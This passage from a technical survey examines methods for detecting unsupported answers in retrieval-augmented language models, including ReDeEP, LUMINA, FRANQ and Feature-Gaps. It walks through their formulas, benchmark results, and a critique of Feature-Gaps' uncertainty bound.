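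Sun and colleagues also substituted random noise for the attention of 32 heads that tend to copy text and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes affected the probability of supported responses more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers did. So these parts matter for producing supported answers, but the experiment does not show whether the two scores measure reliance on the text and on memory.

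### Swapping the document

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, make the same criticism of ReDeEP and measure use of the text more directly. They run the model over the finished answer twice, once with the real document and once with a document from another question. This gives two sets of next-token probabilities at each token, $P$ and $Q$. If the answer depends on the document, the swap should change the probabilities.

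Yeh and colleagues measure the change with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. With the similarity function they chose, it simplifies to

$$\mathcal{E}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_v P(v)\,\hat{e}_v - \sum_v Q(v)\,\hat{e}_v\Big\|^2,$$

where $\hat{e}_v$ is the vector that represents token $v$ in the model, scaled to length 1. Suppose the model is certain of "sixty" with the lease and certain of "thirty" with a random document, and the two tokens' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 - 1.2) = 0.4$. If the model would write "thirty" in either case, the score is 0.

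For memory, LUMINA measures how late in the stack of layers the model settles on its prediction. Let $r_l$ be the probability of the most likely next token according to the logit lens at layer $l$, divided by its final probability and capped at 1. Let $H_l$ be the entropy of that layer's prediction, which is high when the probability is widely spread. For a model with $L$ layers, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}_t = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,(1 - r_l)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l / H_l}.$$

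The score is scaled down if the model wrote a token other than the most likely one. Suppose a toy model has three intermediate layers, each with an entropy of 2. A prediction that is absent from the first two layers and half formed in the third has $r = (0, 0, 0.5)$ and scores 1.5. A prediction that is complete by the second layer has $r = (0, 1, 1)$ and scores 0.33.

The reasoning is that later layers add stored knowledge, so a prediction that forms late relies more on memory. But the score also rises when the intermediate layers are undecided, because the formula makes it increase with their entropy. When Yeh and colleagues tested the two parts of the formula separately, the entropy part did better than the layer part in all four models, so the memory score may partly be measuring ordinary uncertainty.

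The final score is $\lambda\,\mathcal{I}_t - (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{E}_t$, averaged over the answer, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The method doesn't require fitting to labels, although Yeh and colleagues compared values of $\lambda$ on RAGTruth. It needs two runs over the answer, which took 0.54 to 0.88 seconds per response on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 0.72 to 1.17 seconds for ReDeEP.

Yeh and colleagues tested four predictions to check that the scores measure what they should. For example, the context score should be higher with documents than without, and the memory score should be lower. All four predictions held in all four models. However, the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so they could detect even small average differences, which are of little use for judging a single answer.

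The table gives AUROCs for detecting unsupported responses on RAGTruth. Each method scores a response using the model that wrote it. Length-normalised entropy is an output-based score that averages the model's uncertainty over the response. Its figures come from the LUMINA paper because the ReDeEP paper gives identical figures for the two Llama 2 models, apparently by mistake.

| Model | Length-normalised entropy | ReDeEP, original paper | ReDeEP, rerun for LUMINA | LUMINA |
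|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.70 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | not tested | 0.76 | 0.77 |

LUMINA leads clearly on one model and slightly or not at all on the others. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) lists earlier results of 0.824 for ReDeEP and 0.857 for LUMINA. Both match the Llama 2 13B figures, which are each method's best. On Mistral 7B, entropy does almost as well as either method without using hidden states.

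LUMINA's best results are on HalluRAG, a set of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia sentences. Its AUROC there was 0.92 for both Llama 2 models and 0.99 for Mistral, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 for ReDeEP. But the published precision and recall figures are consistent with a test set of just 79 answers per model, 10 to 20 of them unsupported, and the 0.99 seems to be based on about ten unsupported answers.

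RAGTruth also mixes question answering, summarization and descriptions of structured data. LUMINA's scores differ between these tasks, and two of the four validation tests relied on such differences. If the share of unsupported responses also differs between tasks, part of the AUROC comes from telling the tasks apart. In a sample of 50 unsupported responses that LUMINA missed, GPT-5 attributed 64% of the misses to the low scores that summaries generally get. Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating each task separately.

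### Switching the source from inside

Lookback ratios and ReDeEP's scores correlate with unsupported answers, but the correlation might be due to something else, such as the difficulty of the question. Minder and colleagues looked for a part of the hidden state that they could change to make a model switch between answering from the text and answering from memory.

They wrote prompts in which the text contradicted a known fact, and added an instruction either to follow the text or to ignore it. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples until it obeyed these instructions reliably. For two prompts that differed only in the instruction, they took the hidden states $h_s$ and $h_t$ at the last token after layer 16 and replaced one component of $h_t$ with that of $h_s$:

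$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t)\,u.$$

Here $u$ is a unit vector. They adjusted $u$ until this replacement made the model give the other prompt's answer. The replacement left the part of the hidden state orthogonal to $u$ unchanged.

With $u$ fixed, Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component along $u$ by hand, to 6 for the text and −6 for memory. The fine-tuned model answered correctly at both settings (for example, "London" at one and "Paris" at the other) for 83% of the test questions, compared with 95% when it was given written instructions. In the original instruct model, which had no training on the task, the same direction produced both answers in 73% of cases, far more than written instructions did. In the base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, the method failed completely unless the prompt included worked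 examples. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the text and the question stay the same while the answer changes, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. These models have an internal variable that can determine which source they use. Versions of the model in which this variable differed more between the two instructions also performed better on the task, with a correlation of 0.908.

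It is less clear that ordinary errors come from this variable. In Llama, the choice of source seems to settle by layer 16, while layer 24 appears to be important for retrieving the answer, so a model could be set to follow the lease and still retrieve the wrong number. The switch also worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text than when it had to reason from the text. Minder and colleagues did not test the direction as an error detector, but the Feature-Gaps method, covered later, uses its own context-reliance direction to detect errors.

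### What passages do to hidden states

LUMINA's test assumes that a useful document changes the model's predictions more than a random one. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) measured how far adding different passages to a prompt moves the hidden state at its last token. Across three newer models and four question sets, random passages moved the hidden state most, and relevant passages moved it relatively little.

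The large movements coincided with abstention. When the prompt included a random passage, Gemma 3 27B abstained on 97.6% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer unaided and answered only 1.7% correctly. The base version, given the same kind of passage, still answered 89.4% correctly. Instruction training had apparently taught the model to decline when the passage was no use, even if it could answer from memory.

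Relevant passages moved the hidden states little, even on questions the model had got wrong without help. Yeh and Li conclude that such passages often fail to influence the model enough. Their own results partly contradict this, since Gemma 3 27B answered 65.2% of those TriviaQA questions correctly once it had a relevant passage. A small movement can evidently be enough to change the answer, so distance alone is a poor measure of whether a passage helped. LUMINA's context score is also harder to interpret, because it uses a random document for comparison and some of the change it measures may be a shift towards refusing.

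In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) reused ReDeEP's two scores to assess whether a passage helps. They gave six models TriviaQA questions with the original evidence, a version in which another model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, or an unrelated passage.

| Passage | Accuracy, range over six models |
|---|---|
| None | 44–75% |
| Correct | 82–91% |
| Altered to be wrong | 30–41% |
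| Unrelated | 29–73% |

Their measure subtracts the rescaled memory score from the context score, with both averaged over all layers. It separated correct passages from altered ones significantly better than asking the model how confident it was with and without the passage. This suggests that hidden states and attention contain some information about whether a passage is trustworthy, at least when it contradicts a fact the model learned in training.

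In a separate test without passages, Liu and colleagues predicted from activations whether an answer was right, with about 75% accuracy. The gain over always guessing the more common outcome varied by model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best hidden-state classifier reached 78%, compared with 57% for that baseline. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 79% and 74%.

Liu and colleagues expected a high parametric knowledge score to go with a more confident answer, whereas ReDeEP treats it as a sign of error. Both interpretations can make sense. Without a passage, a model can draw only on memory, and drawing on it heavily may mean that the model has learned the answer.

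### When memory is right or the passage is wrong

All three detectors count drawing on memory as a sign that an answer is unreliable. But an answer from memory may be correct, and one copied faithfully from an inaccurate passage is wrong. In *LLM Microscope*, every model did worse with the altered passages than with no passage at all. A detector that scores answers higher for using the text would tend to rate the copied errors as reliable.

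Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the passages don't support it. Whether that is right depends on how the system is used. A tenant asking about a lease needs the lease's own terms, even if they are unusual, while someone asking a web-search system a general question mostly wants a true answer.

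Their method, FRANQ, estimates truth separately for grounded claims, which they call faithful, and for unfaithful ones:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful}).$$

Suppose a claim has a 0.2 chance of being faithful to the text. If it is faithful, it has a 0.9 chance of being true, and if it isn't, it has a 0.6 chance. Its overall chance of being true is $0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66$, but a detector of unsupported claims would rate it at 0.2.

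FRANQ doesn't use hidden states. A separate model, AlignScore, estimates the chance that a claim is faithful. For long answers, FRANQ splits the text into claims and estimates the other two terms from the probability the model gives to each claim. It includes the passages in the prompt for the faithful case and leaves them out for the unfaithful one. For short answers, it uses two measures of how much sampled answers agree. Fadeeva and colleagues then fit two rising curves to turn the scores into probabilities, one using faithful examples and the other using unfaithful ones. They used 500 labelled claims for long answers and 200 labelled answers per dataset for short ones, but the gains levelled off at about 300 claims and 120 answers. On short questions, the method added 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds that a 3-billion-parameter Llama took to answer.

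The table shows PRR, averaged over four question sets, for predicting whether short answers are true. Fadeeva and colleagues calculate PRR using only the part of the curve where at most half the answers are withheld.

| Model | AlignScore alone | Best single output-based score | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.372 | 0.464 | 0.477 |
| Llama 8B | 0.224 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
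| Gemma 12B | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.283 |

The first column supports the objection, because it shows that a passage's support for an answer is a rather poor guide to whether the answer is true. But treating the two cases separately improves on the best ordinary score by only 0.01 to 0.02. On long answers, FRANQ's PRR was between 0.18 and 0.35. It beat the best single score for three models and fell slightly short for the fourth, in a test with only 76 questions.

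Fadeeva and colleagues also had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the passages for the short questions. With Llama 3B, AlignScore's PRR fell to −0.03, slightly worse than withholding answers at random. Semantic entropy scored 0.45 and FRANQ 0.48, but the FRANQ figure comes from a modified version that scores faithful claims by the probability of the answer without the passages. In ordinary use, no one would know in advance that the passages were bad and this version was needed. It also checks passages against the model's memory, so a passage that correctly reports something new could look like a mistake.

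## A bound on epistemic uncertainty from the distance between hidden states

Lookback Lens, ReDeEP and LUMINA are each based on a guess about what goes wrong inside a model, which is then tested by checking whether the resulting score finds errors. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (ICLR 2026), Bakman and colleagues instead define epistemic uncertainty first and then try to derive from the definition what to look for in the hidden states. They describe nearly all earlier scores as heuristic and present this derivation as an advantage of their method, so each step is worth checking.

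### Splitting the cross-entropy

Let $P^*$ be the true distribution of the next token, meaning the one a model would give if it had no shortcomings in its data, design, training or instructions. Let $P$ be the distribution that the actual model gives. Both depend on the question, the text and the part of the answer already written. Bakman and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy from $P^*$ to $P$, which splits into two parts:

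$$-\sum_y P^*(y)\ln P(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y P^*(y)\ln P^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y P^*(y)\ln\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution, $H(P^*)$. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, $\text{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)$, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise.

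Suppose a correct answer to the tenant's question about the lease could begin with "sixty" or "60", each with a true probability of 0.5. The model assigns 0.3 to each and 0.4 to "thirty". Total uncertainty is 1.20, of which 0.69 is aleatoric and 0.51 is epistemic. Better training could remove the epistemic part, but the aleatoric part would remain because there are two ways to write the number.

### Which distribution goes inside the logarithm

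Bakman and colleagues adapted this measure from *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), which has the two distributions the other way round. In that paper, the total is $-\sum_y P(y)\ln P^*(y)$. It splits into an aleatoric part, the model's entropy $H(P)$, and an epistemic part, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)$.

Bakman and colleagues object that uncertainty in the data shouldn't depend on how well someone trained the model. Their counterexample is a model trained with badly chosen settings, such as a far too high learning rate, so that its outputs are almost random. As a made-up example, suppose there are 100 possible tokens. The true distribution gives one token a probability of 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the others, while the model gives every token 0.01.

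| | Truth outside the logarithm | Model outside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Epistemic | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 4.6 | 9.1 |

With the model outside the logarithm, a question that has practically one right answer gets a high aleatoric uncertainty because of bad training.

Schweighofer and colleagues had already accepted this consequence. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty from predicting with the chosen model, and epistemic uncertainty as the additional uncertainty from not using the true model. They argue that these definitions are more useful because nobody can predict with the true model. So the counterexample shows that the two groups define "aleatoric" differently, not that either made a mistake. If aleatoric uncertainty is what remains for a perfect model, the order Bakman and colleagues chose is right.

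In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Kotelevskii and Panov (2024) arrived at the same order from a different starting point. They measure uncertainty by risk, the expected loss of a prediction when outcomes follow the true distribution. They identify aleatoric uncertainty with the lowest risk that any prediction could achieve, which doesn't depend on the model. The model's risk above that minimum is epistemic uncertainty. If the loss is $-\ln P(y)$, the two parts are $H(P^*)$ and $\text{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)$. Other losses give other measures. With the Brier score, the epistemic part is the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities.

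For checking an answer that a model has written, however, the reversed order has something to be said for it. Compare two made-up models:

| | Truth | Model | $\text{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)$ | $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong half the time | "sixty" 0.999, "thirty" 0.001 | "sixty" 0.5, "thirty" 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| Always right, nearly always spells the number out | "sixty" 0.5, "60" 0.5 | "sixty" 0.999, "60" 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

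Bakman and colleagues' definition gives the harmless habit four times as much epistemic uncertainty as the real confusion, because it penalises a model for leaving out things a perfect model might write. Reversing the order would penalise the model for writing things a perfect model wouldn't, which is closer to what an error detector is for.

Experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues give the reversed order some support, though they concern image classifiers. The team trained ten networks per dataset and used the other networks to stand in for the truth. When a single network made the predictions, the measures that worked best for choosing which predictions to keep had that network outside the logarithm and averaged over the possible truths. On a scale that averages accuracy as the system withholds up to half of its predictions, the best measure scored 88.2, slightly above the network's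 own entropy at 87.5, and the baseline scored 79.7.

### Uncertainty that more information would remove

Both versions treat the question and the text as fixed. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty nobody can remove given one input may disappear when the input is more specific. Suppose someone asks "What is the notice period?" without saying whose, and half the people who ask this mean the tenant's, which is sixty days, and half mean the landlord's, which is ninety. Even a perfect model has an entropy of 0.69, which falls to zero once the person says which they meant.

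If $z$ is the full intended question, and $P^*_z$ is the true distribution once the model knows $z$, the aleatoric part splits again:

$$H(P^*) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(P^*_z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{KL}(P^*_z\,\|\,P^*)\big].$$

Vashurin and colleagues call the KL term specification uncertainty and the entropy that remains residual aleatoric uncertainty. Specification uncertainty includes uncertainty caused by a gap in the supplied text. They took 1,000 passages with questions, deleted the key information from a copy of each, and had GPT-5.6 Luna write five possible clarifications of every passage, intact or damaged. Specification uncertainty separated damaged passages from intact ones with an AUROC of 0.77–0.79, compared with 0.52–0.53 for epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary total uncertainty, computed without clarifications, reached 0.73–0.78, so using clarifications improved detection of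 the damaged passages only slightly.

On intact passages, Vashurin and colleagues found that the epistemic part predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.61–0.67, while residual aleatoric uncertainty reached 0.71–0.75. This result is more awkward for Bakman and colleagues, who want to isolate the epistemic part because they expect it to track errors. The low AUROC may be due more to how epistemic uncertainty was estimated than to the concept itself. Vashurin and colleagues measured it by disagreement within small ensembles, either fine-tuned copies of one model or four different models, which they acknowledge is only an approximation. If the models share a misreading, they will agree on it and the measure will miss the error.

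### A perfectly prompted model in place of the truth

$P^*$ is unknown, so we can't compute either part of the split directly. Ensembles take a lot of compute for large language models, and the ensemble calculation always gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero for a single model. Vashurin and colleagues note that the method can't express epistemic uncertainty with one model, so a model that scores zero may still have a lot of it.

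Bakman and colleagues get round this by using one model twice. They replace the truth with the same model under the best possible prompt, which they define as

$$s^* = \arg\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an input and $s$ is a sequence of tokens added to it. They call the model with this prompt the ideal model. Write $Q$ for its distribution. The actual and ideal models have the same weights, and only their hidden states differ. From this point on, "epistemic uncertainty" means $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. They never look for $s^*$, because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. The ideal model serves only as a step in the argument.

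The paper gives two reasons for thinking that a prompt could come close to the truth. One is earlier work suggesting that prompting acts like a form of fine-tuning. The other is a theorem that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that for any computable function, some Transformer will compute it when given a suitable prompt. But the theorem doesn't establish that Llama-3.1-8B is such a Transformer, and a prompt that makes a model compute the right answer may have to contain the facts that the answer depends on.

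The formula for $s^*$ averages over all inputs, so a single prompt has to serve every question. It can tell the model to read carefully, but it can't list every fact that the model never learned. The cost of this shows up when the true epistemic uncertainty is written as

$$\text{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P) = \text{KL}(P^*\,\|\,Q) + \sum_y P^*(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The sum measures how much the best prompt reduces the error. $\text{KL}(P^*\,\|\,Q)$ is the error that remains even with the best prompt, and the approximation discards it. If someone asks about the tenant's notice period without supplying the lease, both the actual and the ideal model might give "sixty" a probability of 0.01. If the true distribution gives "sixty" a probability of 1, the real epistemic uncertainty is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. But the measured value is 0 if the two models also agree on the other tokens, because the approximation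 leaves out error that both models share.

It can even be misclassified as aleatoric uncertainty. If the model still divides its probability between "sixty" and "ninety" under the best prompt, $Q$ has high entropy, and using $Q$ in place of the truth counts that entropy as aleatoric. In an earlier version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Bakman and colleagues avoided the approximation by defining the measure against a hypothetical ideal model from the start. This removes a step from the argument, but the argument then depends on how good that ideal model is.

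The problem matters less when the needed facts are in the text. The lease gives both models the sixty days. The actual model is more likely to lack a habit, such as looking for the right clause or saying that there isn't one, and a general instruction can supply habits. Slobodkin and colleagues' results support this. With a one-sentence hint added to their prompts, their models recognised most of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Even with the hint, the models did worse on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions, though a better prompt might have helped more. But if a model can't combine four facts under any prompt, its ideal version can't either, and the measure will miss those errors just as it misses unknown facts.

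Using a separate prompt for each question would remove the blind spot, because each prompt could contain the answer. The Feature-Gaps method, covered next, adds the correct answer to the passage in a similar way when it fits one of its directions. This is a sensible way to simulate a model that has understood the text, but it differs from the definition, which uses a single best prompt for all questions.

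### The lemma and its proof

Let $h$ and $h^*$ be the last-layer hidden states of the actual and ideal models, and let $W$ be the vocabulary matrix, which both models share. Lemma 1 of Bakman and colleagues is

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^* - h\|.$$

Here $\|h^*-h\|$ is the ordinary length of the difference between the two states, and $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector.

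The proof uses the logits $z = Wh$ and $z^* = Wh^*$, the raw scores that the models turn into probabilities. Let $d = z^* - z$ be the change in the logits, and let $F(z) = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Then $\ln P(i) = z_i - F(z)$ and $\ln Q(i) = z^*_i - F(z^*)$.

1. Putting these into the definition of the KL divergence gives $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i Q(i)\,d_i + F(z) - F(z^*)$.
2. The sum $\sum_i Q(i)\,d_i$ is a weighted average of the entries of $d$. No entry of a vector is larger than the vector's length, so the sum is at most $\|d\|$.
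3. The gradient of $F$ at any point is the list of token probabilities at that point. By the mean value theorem, $F(z) - F(z^*) = -\sum_i r_i d_i$, where $r$ is the list of probabilities at some point between $z$ and $z^*$. A list of probabilities has length at most 1, so this difference is also at most $\|d\|$.
4. Adding the two limits gives $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le 2\|d\|$.
5. Since $d = W(h^*-h)$, its length is at most $\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$, which completes the proof.

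The lemma is correct, but steps 4 and 5 loosen the bound considerably. Steps 1 and 3 together give an exact expression, $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i (Q(i) - r_i)\,d_i$, in which much of the change in the logits can cancel. Step 4 adds the two limits as though nothing cancelled. Step 5 then keeps only the length of $h^*-h$, although some directions affect the output far more than others.

### Why the distance need not rank answers correctly

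Bakman and colleagues reason that estimating the distance is sufficient because $2\|W\|$ is constant and they care only about relative uncertainty. This doesn't follow from an upper bound, which guarantees a small KL divergence when the distance is short enough but allows either a small or a large one when the distance is long.

A made-up model with two tokens and two-dimensional hidden states shows the problem. The rows of $W$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so $\|W\| = \sqrt{2}$.

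| Actual state $h$ | Ideal state $h^*$ | KL divergence | Bound from Lemma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.33 | 2.83 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 8.49 |
| (10, 0) | (20, 0) | 0.000000002 | 28.3 |

The two models disagree noticeably only in the first row, which has the shortest distance, so ranking the three cases by distance puts them in the wrong order.

In the second row, the change adds 3 to both logits, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The KL divergence would still be zero if the 3 were 3,000, so no lower bound that depends only on the distance can be useful. In the third row, the actual model already gives the first token a probability close to 1, and the ideal model gives it a probability even closer to 1.

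A tighter bound helps in part. The expression in step 1 is the gap between the curved function $F$ and its tangent at $z^*$. By Taylor's theorem, this gap is half the variance of the entries of $d$, where the entries have probabilities taken from some point between $z$ and $z^*$. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range of $d$ is at most $2\|d\|^2$. Therefore

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{8}\big(\max_i d_i - \min_i d_i\big)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|W(h^*-h)\|^2.$$

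*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound with a constant of ½ instead of ¼. This version uses logits shifted to average zero and also covers models with different vocabulary matrices.

The quadratic bound is tighter than $2\|d\|$ whenever $\|d\|$ is below 8, and much tighter when $\|d\|$ is small. At $\|d\| = 0.1$, the linear bound is 0.2 and the quadratic bound is 0.0025. The quadratic bound also shrinks at the right rate, since the KL divergence between two nearby distributions falls with the square of the difference. But in the three cases above, $\tfrac14\|d\|^2$ is 0.5, 4.5 and 50, so it still ranks them in the wrong order.

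Centring the logits fixes the second case. Nielsen and colleagues note that adding the same vector to every row of $W$ doesn't change any probability, so one may subtract the average row first. In the example this leaves the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the quadratic bound becomes 0.5, 0 and 50. The centred matrix must multiply $h^*-h$ before one takes the length. Multiplying $\|h^*-h\|$ by the matrix's norm, which is still $\sqrt2$, would give 8.49 again.

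No such fix works for the third case, which is likely to arise in practice because language models are often nearly certain of the next token. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though no linear transformation maps the hidden states of one onto those of the other. They compare models with different vocabulary matrices, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to one model under two prompts. The mechanism is similar, though, in that large relative differences in the probabilities of tokens that both models rate as extremely unlikely barely affect the KL divergence.

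The distance might still correlate with the KL divergence in real models, and both might correlate with errors. Experiments would have to test this, because the lemma doesn't establish it. Bakman and colleagues' experiments compare their final score with correctness, not the distance with the divergence.

### From one distance to many feature gaps

The hidden state of the ideal model is still unknown, so the next step breaks the distance into parts that one might estimate. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so Bakman and colleagues write the last hidden state as the sum of the layers' outputs. (They leave out the vector that enters the first layer, which is harmless, because both models are processing the same token and it cancels.) For each layer they choose a set of vectors from which one can build any possible output. Collecting the vectors $v_i$ from all layers gives $h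 = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ and $h^* = \sum_i \beta_i v_i$, and so

$$\|h^* - h\| = \Big\|\sum_i (\beta_i - \alpha_i)\,v_i\Big\|.$$

Each $\beta_i - \alpha_i$ is a feature gap, the difference between the ideal and the actual model in how strongly feature $i$ is active.

As they point out, this algebra is true of any vectors that span the space, including random ones. The gaps are meaningful only if the vectors correspond to concepts such as honesty. For this they rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which they call broadly accepted and which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in hidden-state space.

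How well the linear representation hypothesis is supported depends on the version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, and found that many assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. The strong version, that models represent all their features as directions, has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Llama 3 8B places numbers on a spiral when it adds them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models of this type, but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

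The weak version holds only that some features are directions. There is plenty of evidence for it, but Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted, because a defender can always say that a feature that fails the test wasn't one of the "some". They propose that anyone making such a claim should name the model, layer, feature and dataset. An early experiment shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When researchers instead used probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

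They also point out that a probe can show that a hidden state contains a feature in linear form, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. The mathematical arguments for linear representation cover only the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

By this standard, the evidence is uneven for the three features that Bakman and colleagues choose: honesty, reliance on the context, and comprehension of the context. Lee and colleagues tabulate studies that include evidence of linear directions for truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2. For reliance on the context, Minder and colleagues found a direction that switches a model between the text and its memory, which is evidence that the model uses the direction, not only that the direction exists. Comprehension has the least evidence.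 It isn't in Lee and colleagues' table, and understanding a passage could well involve different computations for different questions, with no single direction in common.

Even if the features are real directions, their gaps may not be well defined. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, under the hypothesis, a model could store exponentially more features than it has neurons. When there are more feature vectors than dimensions, more than one combination of gaps can produce the same difference. If the vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the difference $(1, 1)$ could be a gap of 1 in each of the first two features, or a gap of 1 in the third alone.

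A dot product doesn't resolve this, because it equals a feature's coefficient only when the feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For example, a hidden state that consists only of the feature $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a dot product of 0.6 with the feature $(1, 0)$, even though $(1, 0)$ isn't active.

Bakman and colleagues then keep only the three chosen features in the sum. They argue that the others matter little because, for example, current models rarely make grammatical errors. But the best prompt might also change an answer's tone or length, which could move the hidden state a long way without making the answer more correct. Dropping the other terms may well improve error detection, but the remaining sum is no longer an upper bound on the KL divergence.

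### The final rescaling

The proof's formula for the token probabilities leaves out a step. Before Llama, Mistral and Qwen models multiply the residual stream by $W$, they divide it by the root mean square of its entries and multiply each entry by a learned number. The lemma applies only if $h$ is the state after this step, but $h$ is the sum of the layers' outputs only if it is the state before it.

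For example, doubling every entry of the residual stream moves the unscaled state by a distance equal to its original length, but the division cancels the doubling, so the probabilities do not change.

Dividing each layer's contribution by the overall scale could repair the sum. If $\rho$ and $\rho^*$ are the scales for the actual and ideal models, the gap for a feature becomes $\beta_i/\rho^* - \alpha_i/\rho$. A feature that is equally active in both models can then have a gap only because other features made one of the totals larger. The error is small when the two scales are close, which is plausible for two prompts that differ by a sentence. This flaw in the derivation probably matters less than the looseness of the bound.

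### From single tokens to whole answers

Everything so far concerns the next token, while a user wants to know whether a whole answer is right. There is an exact way to extend the KL divergence to an answer $y$ of several tokens:

$$\text{KL}\big(Q(y)\,\big\|\,P(y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The average runs over answers that the ideal model would write. Bakman and colleagues instead use the one answer that the actual model wrote, and average its hidden states over all the tokens.

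Averaging over tokens can hide an error in a single word. Once the model has written "thirty", the ideal model would also continue with "days", so their predictions match again after that. Suppose the answer has eight tokens, with a KL divergence of 4 at "thirty" and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.5. A second eight-token answer correctly says sixty days, but in a chattier style than the ideal model would use, and has a divergence of 0.6 at every token. Its average is also 0.6, so the correct answer has the higher average uncertainty.

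## Feature-Gaps: three directions fitted from 256 labelled answers

Nobody has the ideal model, so the distance to its hidden state can't be computed. Feature-Gaps, the method Bakman and colleagues build on their derivation, instead uses three measurements on the actual model and fits their weights to answers that a judge has marked right or wrong. The measurements stand for honesty (not lying on purpose), context reliance (using the text instead of parametric knowledge) and context comprehension (extracting the relevant information from the text). In the lease example, a model that answers "thirty" from memory should score low on reliance, and one that gives the landlord's "ninety" should score low on comprehension.

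### Fitting the directions

The method starts from a set of questions with their texts and gold answers, 256 of them in the main experiments. The model answers each question under an ordinary prompt, taking the most likely token at every step. That answer then stays fixed, and the model rereads it under pairs of contrasting prompts:

- For honesty, one prompt includes "Be honest with your answer. Do not give unfactual information. Do not lie." The other includes "Be a liar. Give unfactual information. Tell a lie."
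- For context reliance, one prompt includes "Do not use your own knowledge. Just look at the context." The other includes "Use your own knowledge. Ignore the context."
- For context comprehension, both prompts are the ordinary one, but one of them has the gold answer added to the end of the text, as if the model had already found it.

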